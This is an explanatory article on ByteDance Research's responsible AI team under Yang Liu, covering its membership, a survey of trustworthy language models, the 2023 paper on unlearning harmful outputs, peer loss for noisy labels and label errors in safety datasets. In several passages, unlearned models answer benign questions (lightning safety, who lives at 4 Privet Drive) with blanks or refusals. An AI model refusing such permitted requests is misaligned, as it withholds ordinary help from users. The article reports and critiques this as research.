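# ByteDance Research's responsible AI team under Yang Liu: unlearning, noisy labels and fairness

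## The team, its members and the problems it worked on

ByteDance, the Chinese technology company behind TikTok, had a small group of researchers at ByteDance Research in the United States who worked on responsible AI. They studied large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. They wanted to measure whether these models are safe and fair, and to stop them from giving answers they should not give. The group's best-known paper, on machine unlearning, appeared in October 2023. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the effect of chosen training data or to stop a chosen behavior. Yang Liu, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, co-wrote the paper and also works on two older problems: learning from data in which some labels are wrong, and telling whether a model treats groups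 of people equally.

### Members and affiliations

The affiliations on the team's papers are the best evidence of who belonged to it. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) lists Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu at ByteDance Research in San Jose, California. By the time they presented the work at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference, only Xu still listed the company. The slides place Yao in Meta's generative AI group and Liu at UC Santa Cruz, with a note that both had done the work at ByteDance Research. A reader who knows only the later version could easily take the paper for a collaboration between two companies and a university.

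Liu's university career is easier to date than his time at ByteDance. In June 2024 he gave a talk on the unlearning paper for a Chinese online seminar series. The biography published with the announcement (VALSE, 2024) lists a doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2015, a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard from 2016 to 2018, and an assistant professorship at UC Santa Cruz from 2019 onward. It lists no ByteDance post, although the talk was about ByteDance research. The preprint places Liu at the company in October 2023, when he was also at Santa Cruz, but he gave the talk under the university's name alone.

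Liu is the last author of the unlearning paper, a position that in this field usually goes to the senior researcher, and the first author of the team's survey of trustworthy language models. This is consistent with the common description of Liu as the team's leader but doesn't confirm it, because author lists don't include job titles or start dates.

ByteDance employs a second Yang Liu, who works on a related subject. According to a personal home page, this Liu has been a technical lead in ByteDance's Security Department since 2020, holds a doctorate from the Australian National University, and has worked on AgentArmor, which defends AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The computer science bibliography dblp numbers authors who share a name, and lists the Santa Cruz researcher as *Yang Liu 0018*.

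ByteDance used the phrase "responsible AI" for other groups before the San Jose papers. Zhang (2021), in *[Jobs] Research Scientists at ByteDance AI Lab, London, UK*, advertised posts in a new machine learning fairness team at TikTok's London office and listed the research area as "Responsible AI". A mention of ByteDance's responsible AI work therefore does not necessarily refer to Liu and his co-authors.

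### Concordia AI's list of Chinese safety groups

In May 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that follows AI safety in China, included the team in a list of research groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia's staff collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They kept only work on frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. They treated the last two or three names on each paper as "anchor" authors, assuming that these people had probably guided the research. They listed a group if at least one of its members had anchored three or more of the papers.

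Eleven groups met Concordia's criteria, and the ByteDance Responsible AI team was one of four new to the list. The previous list, from October 2023, named thirteen groups under a looser rule. Most of the eleven were in universities, and most were in Beijing or Shanghai. Concordia left ByteDance off its map of the groups' locations, noting that researchers based in the US had done the relevant work. The team is therefore "Chinese" in the sense that it works for a Chinese company.

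Concordia credited the team with two papers on unlearning and one on watermarking, which puts a hidden statistical pattern into a model's text so that a detector can recognize the text as machine-made.

Three papers in about a year is a low threshold. Concordia's monthly averages imply a pool of roughly 130 papers, so a group could qualify with a little over 2% of them. The rule identifies people who kept publishing on frontier safety when few in China did, but it does not measure whether their results held up. As a rough proxy for quality, Concordia also checked whether anchor authors had won or been in the running for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. ByteDance was among the eight groups with someone who met at least one of these criteria. Concordia called such measures incomplete and lagging.

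### The survey of trustworthy language models

Two months before the unlearning preprint, Liu, Yao, Ton and colleagues (2023) set out a much wider agenda in *Trustworthy LLMs*. They wrote that OpenAI had spent six months aligning GPT-4 (making it behave as people intend) before its release, yet developers elsewhere had no clear guidance on how to check whether a model's answers fit social norms, values and regulations. They therefore proposed a checklist with seven categories and 29 sub-categories.

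*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a later review, summarizes the scheme's seven categories. Reliability means giving accurate and consistent information. Safety covers harmful or illegal content and breaches of privacy. Fairness concerns biased answers and whether the model works equally well for all its users. Adherence to social norms covers toxic language and cultural sensitivity. Resistance to misuse concerns whether someone can use the model for propaganda or fraud. Explainability and reasoning concerns whether the model can give sound grounds for an answer, and robustness concerns whether it still works when the input contains typing errors or deliberate tricks.

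Liu and his co-authors then chose eight of the 29 sub-categories, designed tests for them and ran the tests on several widely used models. In these tests, more aligned models were generally more trustworthy overall, but how much alignment helped depended on the category. The researchers concluded that developers should test each property separately rather than rely on one overall impression of how aligned a model is.

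Developers at the time usually aligned models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second.

A comparison of widely used models is weak evidence about what RLHF does, because such models also differ in size, training text and maker. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) examined the effect more directly, looking at toxicity, stereotypes, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy in models aligned with general-purpose preference data. RLHF did not reliably improve these properties and often made them worse. This result fits the second half of the survey's finding, the unevenness, much better than the first. It also gave some support to the search for a more targeted tool than RLHF,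 which Yao, Xu and Liu were proposing.

The survey had nine authors, so the team and its collaborators extended beyond the three people who wrote the unlearning paper. One of them, Jean-François Ton, now describes himself as a senior research scientist in London at ByteDance Seed, the company's AI research unit. The last author was Hang Li, director of the company's Toutiao AI Lab. In *Bytedance's Responsible AI*, a talk on company policy, Li named openness, accountability, fairness, privacy and security as ByteDance's principles. Li discussed them largely in relation to content platforms, covering data protection, transparent recommendation algorithms and variety in what users see. The survey applied some of the same concerns to chatbots, where the system writes the content itself.

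The survey measured models from 2023, so its results are now of historical interest, but its list of categories has lasted longer. In February 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026) featured it as the thirtieth framework in the repository's collection of published AI risk classifications.

### Unlearning, noisy labels and fairness

Suppose a novelist finds that a language model can recite pages of her book, and asks the developer to remove it. The developer could delete the book from the training data and train the model again from the beginning. That is the classical standard for machine unlearning: the changed model should be indistinguishable from one that never had the data. Write $D$ for the full training data, $D_f$ for the forget set (the examples whose influence is to go), $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. The standard then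 asks that

$$U(A(D), D_f) \approx A(D \setminus D_f),$$

where the right-hand side is the model retrained without the forget set. An unlearning method is worth having if it reaches nearly the same result at a small fraction of the cost.

This standard is hard to apply to large language models. Yao and colleagues pointed out that retraining costs too much for anyone to produce the retrained model needed for comparison, and that the training text is often inaccessible anyway. Meeting the standard also may not give people what they want from unlearning. If a thousand websites quote the novel, a model retrained without the book itself may still recite its famous passages, which would leave the novelist dissatisfied even though the model fully meets the standard.

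Yao, Xu and Liu therefore targeted the model's behavior. They wanted its answers to prompts in the forget set to differ as much as possible from the bad answers recorded there, while its other answers stayed the same. The recorded examples could represent a general concept such as harmfulness, so they did not have to come from the training data. If none of them did, the classical standard of retraining without the forget set would not help, because it would reproduce the original model, including its bad behavior.

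The authors proposed using unlearning to remove harmful answers, copyrighted text, false statements that a model presents as fact, the data of users who withdraw their consent, and content that a platform's rules no longer allow. Such rules change often, and the authors cited TikTok's among their examples. Their method needs only examples of bad answers, whereas RLHF, as they described it, also needs good answers, which people often have to write.

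Noisy labels are a more ordinary problem. Many models learn from examples labeled by people, who sometimes make mistakes. For example, annotators labeling 1,000 online comments, 100 of them abusive, might miss 30 of the abusive comments and wrongly mark 45 of the harmless ones. The dataset would then list 115 comments as abusive, when only 70 of them are. A filter that judged every comment correctly would disagree with 75 of the labels and score 92.5%, while one that had learned to copy the annotators' mistakes would score 100%. Researchers who study noisy labels look for ways to train the first kind of filter using only the flawed labels, and to find out how flawed those labels are. RLHF has the same problem, since it relies on human judgments that may also be wrong.

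To study fairness across groups, researchers compare how a model treats people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, and whether some groups bear more of its mistakes. Suppose the comment filter wrongly removes 50 of every 1,000 harmless comments by men and 150 of every 1,000 by women. Its overall accuracy may look excellent even though it removes women's harmless comments at three times the rate of men's.

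People disagree about which rates to compare. One option is to require equal error rates, as in this example, and another is to require that the filter remove an equal share of each group's comments. These requirements can conflict. If one group posted twice as many abusive comments per thousand as the other, a filter that made no errors would meet the first requirement but not the second, because it would remove twice as large a share of that group's comments.

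Liu's interest in labels and fairness came from his university work. His UC Santa Cruz page describes his central question as "learning from dynamic and noisy data" and lists the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, Amazon and others, but not ByteDance, as funders of his research. According to his VALSE biography, he was also the lead investigator on a National Science Foundation award for fairness in AI.

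### ByteDance's safety team of 2026

ByteDance returned to the subject on a larger scale in October 2026. Its Seed unit set up an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers for posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, AsiaOne reported in *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Seed promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier model teams. The planned research includes safety training, automated searches for vulnerabilities, and tools to monitor and explain what models do. Seed also said it would seek independent testing. Such openness is rare among the large Chinese developers. The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, called Seed the first Chinese frontier lab with a separate safety and alignment department.

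Yan Lin will lead the department and report to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, according to an internal email obtained by The Paper and reported by TechNode in *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). TechNode also reports that members of "the existing Responsible AI team" will move into the department, along with some employees from the Chat team. Concordia used the name "Responsible AI team" in 2024 for the group behind the unlearning paper, but it is unclear whether any of the same people are involved. TechNode does not name anyone who is moving or connect the move to the earlier papers, and Yao and Liu had both listed other employers by the end of 2024.

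## The 2023 paper on unlearning in language models

Yao and colleagues asked how much a team could do with only prompts and the bad answers its chatbot gave to them, if it had no good answers written by people and no second model to supply them. A small company might be in this position if users report bad answers but nobody has written down what the chatbot should have said.

The researchers wanted the model to give answers unlike the recorded bad ones and otherwise behave as before. They also wanted the effect to carry over to similar prompts not used in unlearning, with far less computation than retraining. They did not require good answers to harmful prompts or a match with a retrained model. Without examples of good answers, a team cannot train a model to give them, so the researchers counted an unrelated reply, or even nonsense, as success.

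They justified this modest target by its cost. Finding bad answers through users and testers is much cheaper than paying writers to produce good ones, and software can automate much of the search. They also argued that bad answers usually do far more damage than good answers can make up for. A team that cannot afford to work on both should therefore stop the bad answers first.

The argument for returning meaningless text instead of an answer is persuasive for instructions on how to hurt someone, but less so for some of the prompts in the paper's own data. One of the "harmful" test prompts asks how to lower the risk of being hit by lightning. The original Llama 2 advised against standing under a tall tree, but after unlearning it returned a meaningless string.

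### The update rule

Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers a loss. Yao and colleagues kept this procedure and built the loss from three terms:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps, $\nabla$ for the gradient (the direction in which a quantity rises fastest), and each $\epsilon$ for a weight that the user chooses. The forget and mismatch terms use the standard loss for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

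$$L(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}; \theta),$$

which adds up how improbable each token of the answer is under the model, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of one. The sum covers only the answer. Including the prompt's tokens as well made unlearning much less effective.

The forget term is this loss with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{fgt}} = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{fgt}}} L(x, y; \theta_t)$$

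Lowering $L_{\text{fgt}}$ raises the loss on the bad answers, which is gradient ascent. For example, if the model's probability for a bad token drops from 0.5 to 0.01, the loss on that token rises from $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$ to $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$. Nothing in the term stops the loss from rising further.

The paper gives the example of a prompt asking how to hurt people most efficiently, to which an unaligned model is likely to reply with "Gun", "Poison" or "Fire". It argues that RLHF would need many rounds of good and bad examples to make such words less likely than harmless ones, while gradient ascent lowers their probability directly. But ascent does not determine which words replace them. Suppose "Gun" has a probability of 0.5, "Poison" 0.3, and everything else 0.2. If "Gun" falls to 0.01 and the rest keep their relative odds, "Poison" rises to 0.59. Lowering "Poison" then requires other bad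 examples that contain it.

Random mismatch gives the model something else to say. It trains the model to answer each forget-set prompt with responses drawn from a set $Y$ of unrelated ones, which the user can take from the normal set:

$$L_{\text{rdn}} = \sum_{x \in D_{\text{fgt}}} \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y' \in Y} L(x, y'; \theta_t)$$

A model can stop giving a bad answer because it has lost that answer or because it can no longer write coherent text. The authors expected the mismatch term to make the second outcome less likely, because the random responses are at least grammatical.

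They also gave a mathematical reason for it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on a bad answer and $r$ the gradient of the loss on a random one. A small step of size $\lambda$ with ascent alone raises the loss on the bad answer by about $\lambda \lVert g \rVert^2$. If the model is almost certain of the bad answer, as with a memorized passage, $g$ is close to zero and ascent hardly gets started. With mismatch, the rise is about

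$$\lambda \left( \lVert g \rVert^2 - g \cdot r \right).$$

Suppose $g$ has length 0.01 and $r$ has length 1 and points in the opposite direction. Ascent alone then contributes $0.0001\lambda$, and mismatch adds $0.01\lambda$, a hundred times as much. But if $r$ points the same way as $g$, the extra term works against forgetting. In either case, the extra term also vanishes as $g$ goes to zero. The authors wrote only that they hoped some randomly chosen answers would point the right way, so this is a reason to try the term but doesn't prove that it works.

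The last term keeps the model's other behavior in place. For every position in a normal answer, it compares the original model's probabilities for the next token, $P_o$, with the current model's, $P_t$:

$$L_{\text{nor}} = \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{nor}}} \sum_i \text{KL}\left( P_o(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\Vert\, P_t(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \right)$$

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the paper uses the forward version, with the original model first. RLHF normally uses the reverse. Suppose the original model gives two acceptable words a probability of 0.5 each, and the new model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Forward KL is then 1.61, while reverse KL is 0.64. The forward version therefore penalizes the new model more heavily for dropping a word that the original model was likely to produce.

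### Lessons from trial runs

Before settling on this rule, the researchers tried ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, and found that the loss was a poor measure of progress. After about 200 batches of training examples, the loss had passed 60, but the model still gave offensive answers. These stopped only near 1,000 batches, when the model produced nothing but whitespace. A loss of 60 on a single token would mean a probability of around $10^{-26}$. But the loss covers only the recorded answers, so a model can become extremely unlikely to produce those and still give other offensive ones. The researchers therefore continued for three to five times as many batches after the loss had risen sharply.

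By then ascent had also ruined the model's ordinary answers. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed the heading "Answer" over and over. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) later named this kind of failure "catastrophic collapse". Yao and colleagues had defended ascent partly on the ground that large models can tolerate it better than small classifiers can, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that normal performance "deteriorates easily". Continuing ordinary training on normal examples did not protect that performance well. Keeping the model's probabilities close to the original's worked best, which is why they used the KL term.

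The forget set and the normal set also need the same format. If the forget set consists of questions and answers and the normal set consists of book passages, the model can learn to respond badly to any question, whatever its topic. The team therefore paired questions with questions and book text with book text.

### Three experiments

The team ran the method on OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and the base version of Llama 2 7B. They used the base version because Meta had already aligned the chat version. Each unlearning run lasted 1,000 batches of one or two examples, or at most 2,000 examples.

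In the test on harmful answers, they took the forget set from PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains questions and answers with safety labels, and the normal set from TruthfulQA, which contains factual questions. They tested each model on 200 prompts from the forget set, 200 similar but unseen prompts, and 200 normal prompts. The main measure was the harmful rate.

To test unlearning on copyrighted text, the researchers bought an e-book of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and trained the models on it, so that the models had something to unlearn. They gave each model 200 characters from the book and compared the next 200 characters of its output with the real text. If the overlap passed a threshold, they counted it as a leak. They used 100 prompts from the part of the book that the models had unlearned, 100 from the rest of it, and 100 from BookCorpus, a collection of other books.

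For false statements, the forget set came from HaluEval, a collection of misleading questions with wrong answers, and the normal set was again TruthfulQA. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was at least 10% more similar to the wrong answer than to the correct one.

The table gives the results under the label "GA", for gradient ascent, on prompts from the forget set.

| Model | Harmful rate | Leak rate | Hallucination rate |
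|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 47% → 1% | 15% → 0% | 58.5% → 11% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% → 1.5% | 74% → 0% | 60% → 10.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 49.5% → 13% |

The drop carried over to unseen prompts, where Llama 2's harmful rate fell from 51.5% to 1%, its leak rate from 81% to 0%, and its hallucination rate from 45.5% to 8.5%. The baseline, which was Llama 2 trained further on BookCorpus, hardly changed these rates.

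The "GA" label is misleading because those runs also included the KL term and left out only the mismatch term. Only the trial runs used gradient ascent alone, and it wrecked the model.

The models reached these low rates mostly because their output had no content. After unlearning, the typical answer to a harmful prompt or a misleading question was whitespace, and the typical continuation of *Harry Potter* was a single character repeated. The authors acknowledged this and tracked it with a diversity score, the share of different tokens in the output. They took a high score as a sign of informative text, but it is an unreliable one. Llama 2 under "GA" scored 0.953 on the harmful prompts in the forget set, the highest of any model on those prompts, although the printed samples are mostly the fragment "text" repeated without spaces.

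The other measures also have problems. The harmful rate came from a moderation model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the forget set. The paper presents this as a reason to trust the model. The model should recognize the kinds of bad answers found in that dataset, but it also inherits any mistakes in the dataset's labels. The "unseen" prompts came from the same dataset, so the experiment does not show how the method handles other kinds of harm.

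The leak rate overstates how much the models had memorized, because it counts loose imitation as leakage. When the researchers trained OPT-1.3B further on BookCorpus, its leak rate rose from 15% to 78%, which they attributed to the model writing longer, invented passages about Harry Potter's world. The leak rate is therefore the wrong test for a copyright holder who wants to know whether the model can recite the book, although a drop to 0% on such a broad measure implies that the recitation stopped too.

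The measure seems to have the opposite fault with hallucinations. OPT-2.7B had a diversity score of 0.001 after unlearning, so its answers contained practically nothing, yet 10.5% of them still counted as hallucinations. Yao and colleagues took this as evidence that hallucination is harder to unlearn, but much of the remainder is probably noise in the similarity score. They also noted that the model could pass this test without learning any facts, just by distinguishing HaluEval's misleading questions from TruthfulQA's straightforward ones and not answering the misleading ones. A filter in front of the model could do the same, and they did not compare their method with one.

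They judged the damage to normal answers mainly with a reward model, a program that scores how good an answer is, and concluded that quality had stayed at a similar level. The samples from OPT-1.3B after the hallucination experiment cast doubt on that. They printed eight of its "GA" answers to normal questions. Seven are jumbles of common words and one is blank, yet the average reward fell only from −3.60 to −3.92. Because the score barely changed when the answers became unintelligible, it cannot establish that a model is still useful.

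### The comparison with RLHF

The paper's boldest claim is that unlearning aligned a model better than RLHF in 2% of the computing time. The comparison used only OPT-1.3B, and RLHF was run on PKU-SafeRLHF with mostly default settings. RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good answers, and the paper also reports results after this stage alone. Unlearning took about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

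| Method | Harmful rate, seen prompts | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Diversity, seen prompts | Reward on normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 53% | 0.787 | −3.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 38% | 0.801 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 | −3.21 |
| "GA" | 1% | 3% | 0.118 | −3.84 |
| "GA" with mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.832 | −2.98 |
| "GA" with template | 1% | 3% | 0.864 | −3.26 |

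"GA" gave 2 harmful answers to the 200 seen prompts, compared with 8 for RLHF, and 6 to the 200 unseen prompts, compared with 15. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the combined difference (8 against 23 out of 400) is. "GA" probably gave fewer harmful answers than RLHF, but most of its answers were blank and therefore harmless.

Adding mismatch seems to remove this objection, since diversity rises to 0.832, close to RLHF's level. But the method then loses its advantage over RLHF, with 12 harmful answers to RLHF's 8 on seen prompts and 14 to RLHF's 15 on unseen ones. The answers were also less rich than the diversity score suggests. Of the 14 replies to harmful prompts printed in the paper for this model, ten are blank, two are a single word, and two are sentences about something else, one of them on the size of the solar system. A one-word reply gets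 a perfect diversity score because it contains no repetition.

Yao and colleagues anticipated the complaint about nonsense. They wrote that nonsense is the best result anyone could expect without examples of good answers, which RLHF had. This is a fair defense of the method but a weaker defense of the comparison, because the good examples were there to teach the model to give helpful answers, and the harmful rate doesn't measure helpfulness. It is fairer to say that unlearning suppressed harmful answers about as well as RLHF, with far less computation, but did not teach the model what to say instead. In their conference slides, they described the result as "comparable" to RLHF.

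As a practical remedy, they also trained the model to answer forget-set prompts with a fixed refusal, "I can't assist it," instead of random responses. The harmful rates were 1% and 3%, the same as for "GA", and diversity was 0.864, a score that is easy to reach because the refusal never repeats a word. Still, a refusal is clearer to users than a blank reply, which looks like a fault. The variant departs slightly from the rule of using only bad examples, because somebody has to write the refusal, but writing one sentence takes almost no effort. They mentioned an even simpler fix, which is to leave the training unchanged, check each output for nonsense and replace any nonsense with the refusal.

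### The NeurIPS 2024 version

In their 2023 NeurIPS workshop abstract, Yao and colleagues called their paper the first to explore unlearning in language models. They changed this to "among the first" in the full 2024 conference version, but kept the same results in the tables and the claim of beating RLHF.

In the conference version, Yao and colleagues dropped the claim that random mismatch helps to preserve normal performance, although their slides kept it. The evidence for it was weak. The reward on normal prompts was higher with mismatch than under "GA" for all three models in the harmfulness experiment. But for OPT-1.3B it was also 0.6 points higher than for the original model, which they attributed to chance. Chance could therefore also explain the 0.3-point gap between the two methods on OPT-2.7B. In addition, the mismatch run on OPT-1.3B used a learning rate ten times lower than the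 "GA" run, which by itself would tend to do less damage.

Yao and colleagues added a comparison with Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich's 2023 method, which trains a model to answer as if it had never read *Harry Potter*. Such a model may say that Harry Potter is an actor or a writer. Yao and colleagues thought it better for a model to give no meaningful answer than a false one. They declined to test their method against later ones, saying the comparison would be unfair because many of these built on it.

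The samples in the conference version show rows of refusals where the preprint has rows of blanks, because the researchers ran them through a nonsense detector and replaced whatever it caught with "I can't assist it." In the conference's checklist, they stated that they had run no statistical tests because these would cost too much with language models. Repeated training runs would have been expensive, but they could have run a test on the existing counts at little expense.

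They also added the limitation that the method may cause refusals on normal prompts. In one example from the samples, the OPT-1.3B model with mismatch is asked who lives at 4 Privet Drive, the Dursleys' address in *Harry Potter*. It returned a blank in the preprint and "I can't assist it." in the conference version.

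## Learning from wrong labels and measuring fairness

In the unlearning experiments by Yao and colleagues, both the forget set and the harmful rate depended on safety labels, some of which may be wrong. Liu had been studying wrong labels at UC Santa Cruz since at least 2019. Much of that work relies on the idea that researchers can correct for mistakes without seeing the right answers by comparing imperfect sources whose mistakes are unrelated. A recurring weakness of this approach is that real mistakes are often related.

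### Peer loss

Most earlier methods for training on noisy labels needed to know the error rates, such as how often annotators mark an abusive comment as harmless. These rates are hard to estimate without correct labels. In *Peer Loss Functions*, Liu and Guo (2019) proposed a loss function that doesn't require the error rates. They did this work at universities, Liu at UC Santa Cruz and Hongyi Guo at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

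They took the idea from peer prediction, a set of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check the truth. One such method pays a person for agreeing with a colleague about the same item and deducts pay for agreeing about unrelated items. Someone who always gives the most popular answer then earns nothing on average. In peer loss, the classifier takes the place of the person and the noisy labels take the place of the colleague. For an input $x$ with recorded label $\tilde{y}$, Liu and Guo draw two other examples, $j$ and $k$, at random and pair the input of one with the label of the other:

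$$\ell_{\text{peer}} = \ell\big(f(x),\, \tilde{y}\big) - \ell\big(f(x_j),\, \tilde{y}_k\big)$$

Suppose there are two classes. Let $e_+$ be the share of truly positive examples that annotators record as negative, and $e_-$ the share of truly negative ones that they record as positive. Write $\ell(+)$ and $\ell(-)$ for the loss of the classifier's output against each label. If the true label is positive, the expected loss against the recorded label is

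$$(1-e_+)\,\ell(+) + e_+\,\ell(-) = (1-e_+-e_-)\,\ell(+) + \big[e_-\,\ell(+) + e_+\,\ell(-)\big].$$

If the true label is negative, the result is $(1-e_+-e_-)\,\ell(-)$ plus the same bracket. Noise therefore shrinks the ordinary loss by a constant factor and adds a bracket that has nothing to do with the truth. The bracket is what misleads ordinary training. The randomly paired label has gone through the same noise, so its expected loss contains the same bracket, and the subtraction cancels it:

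$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{noisy}}[\ell_{\text{peer}}] = (1-e_+-e_-)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[\ell_{\text{peer}}]$$

With error rates of 20% and 30%, the factor is 0.5. Halving every classifier's expected loss does not change which classifier has the lowest loss.

For example, half the comments in a dataset might be abusive, with annotators missing 30% of those and wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. A perfect filter would disagree with 25% of the labels and 50% of the randomly paired labels, so its peer loss would be 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. With correct labels, it would be −0.5. A filter that passes every comment would score 0 in both cases.

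The result holds under three conditions. Within each class, the chance of a wrong label must not depend on the input. The two classes' rates of wrong labels must add up to less than 1, so that the labels are better than guesses. The classes must also be equally common, because when the underlying loss counts mistakes, minimizing peer loss minimizes the sum of the two classes' error rates, whatever their sizes. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 comments are abusive. One filter catches all of them but removes 90 harmless comments, for error rates of 0% and 10%. Another misses 20 abusive comments and removes 9 harmless ones, for error rates of 20% and 1%. The first filter has the lower peer loss, even though it makes 90 mistakes and the second makes 29.

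Liu and Guo proved that when the classes are unequal in size, the resulting error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most the difference between the class shares. Here that difference is 0.8, so the bound guarantees little. They proposed weighting the subtracted term to fix this, but the right weight depends on the label error rates, which the method was meant to avoid needing. They instead tuned the weight on held-out data with noisy labels.

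Noisy labels also still increase the amount of data needed. In the bound for balanced classes, a factor of 0.5 doubles the possible excess error, so a developer needs four times as many examples for the same guarantee.

In tests on small datasets with simulated noise, peer loss often did well. On a balanced diabetes dataset with error rates of 20% and 40%, it reached 75.5% accuracy, against 59.6% for ordinary training and 68.1% for an older correction that used the true error rates. But on an unbalanced image dataset with the same error rates, it did much worse than a rival method, reaching 67.2% against 86%. The simulated noise was random within each class, so these tests did not measure how peer loss performs when it is not.

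### How real annotators go wrong

To find out how people mislabel things, Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel two standard image collections (*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, 2021). The researchers were at Santa Cruz, the University of Sydney and the Japanese institute RIKEN, and ByteDance was not involved. One of the collections, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Three workers labeled each image, and the base pay was three cents per ten images.

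Individual labels were wrong 17% to 18% of the time, judged against the official ones. A majority vote among the three workers cut this to 9.03%. The researchers also built a deliberately hard "worst" set by choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three had given one, and 40.21% of its labels are wrong. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, each image got a label from only one worker, and 40.20% of these labels were wrong. Some were not really mistakes, because workers tended to choose "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label is usually "flatfish".

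The workers' mistakes followed a pattern. They mixed up trucks and cars much more often than other classes. The published figures also imply that all three workers gave the same wrong label to about 240 images. Independent mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would produce about three such images.

A noise transition matrix describes confusion between classes but doesn't capture differences within a class, such as a blurry truck being harder to recognize than a sharp one. To test for such differences, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures and compared the mistakes in each cluster. They repeated this with simulated noise that had the same average transition matrix. The human error rates varied across clusters far more than chance could explain ($p \approx 10^{-36}$), which violates peer loss's condition that mistakes depend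 only on the class.

The violation measurably reduced accuracy. Peer loss still beat ordinary training on the "worst" labels, 82% accuracy to 77.69%. But both did better with simulated noise of the same average rates, peer loss by 4.67 points and ordinary training by 9. On CIFAR-100 the gaps were small, and peer loss did slightly worse with simulated noise. By 2021 other methods had overtaken peer loss. DivideMix, which trains two networks and tries to separate the wrongly labeled images from the rest, reached 92.56% on the "worst" set.

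### Wrong labels in safety datasets

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) also aimed to detect individual wrong labels, in datasets that developers use to train harmless language models. They listed their affiliations as UC Santa Cruz and Docta.ai, not ByteDance. Docta.ai shares its name with their open-source cleaning tool.

Their tool converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the texts closest to it. It assumes that close neighbors have the same true label, so three neighboring texts act like three annotators judging one text. Let $p$ be the share of texts that are truly unsafe, $a$ the chance that an unsafe text has the label "unsafe", and $b$ the chance that a safe text has it. The chances that one, two or three neighbors all have the label "unsafe" are then

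$$pa + (1-p)b, \qquad pa^2 + (1-p)b^2, \qquad pa^3 + (1-p)b^3.$$

The tool counts how often each pattern occurs and solves for the three unknowns. For example, if the patterns occur 55%, 42.5% and 36.85% of the time, then $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$. Swapping the two classes gives a second solution, but the assumption that labels are better than guesses rules it out.

In this example, 10 of the 55 texts labeled "unsafe" (18%) are really safe. The tool therefore flags the 18% of "unsafe" texts whose labels agree least with those of their neighbors, and changes their labels.

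Zhu and colleagues applied the tool to 11 datasets, seven made from online comments and four from conversations with chatbots. They found that 6.16% of the labels were wrong on average, and 4.46% in PKU-SafeRLHF, which supplied the harmful examples for the unlearning paper. One of the corrected entries in that dataset is a list of insults for French people that annotators had marked as safe. If the errors were spread evenly, up to about 90 of the 2,000 examples in an unlearning run would have the wrong label, and the model would learn to avoid some good answers.

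Anthropic's Harmless dataset had the highest rate, 15.11%, largely because of how the researchers relabeled it. The original data records which of two conversations is less harmful. The researchers split each pair and labeled the less harmful one "harmless", even if both were harmful. When they kept the pairs together, the tool flagged 5.4%.

People did not check most of the flagged labels. The tool's estimated transition matrix for PKU-SafeRLHF implies that 10.7% to 12.5% of the labels are wrong, more than twice the share it changed. The researchers took such gaps as a sign that the tool is cautious. Another explanation is that neighboring examples sometimes have different true labels. A refusal and a helpful reply to the same dangerous question share most of their words, and the method would count a correct difference between their labels as noise.

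Fixing the labels seemed to improve safety classifiers considerably. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the accuracy of BERT, a small language model, rose from 86.04% to 91.38%. But the researchers had also cleaned the test labels, which makes the test easier. On test examples where the old and new labels agreed, accuracy rose only from 90.22% to 91.28%, though this comparison may understate the gain because it leaves out every disputed example. The most convincing test used 2,000 online comments, with the disputed cases relabeled by staff by hand. BERT's F1 score, which combines how many toxic comments a classifier catches with how often it is right when it flags one, rose from 47.33% to 53.89%. GPT-2's rose from 41.27% to 55.16%.

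### Scoring answers without a trusted answer

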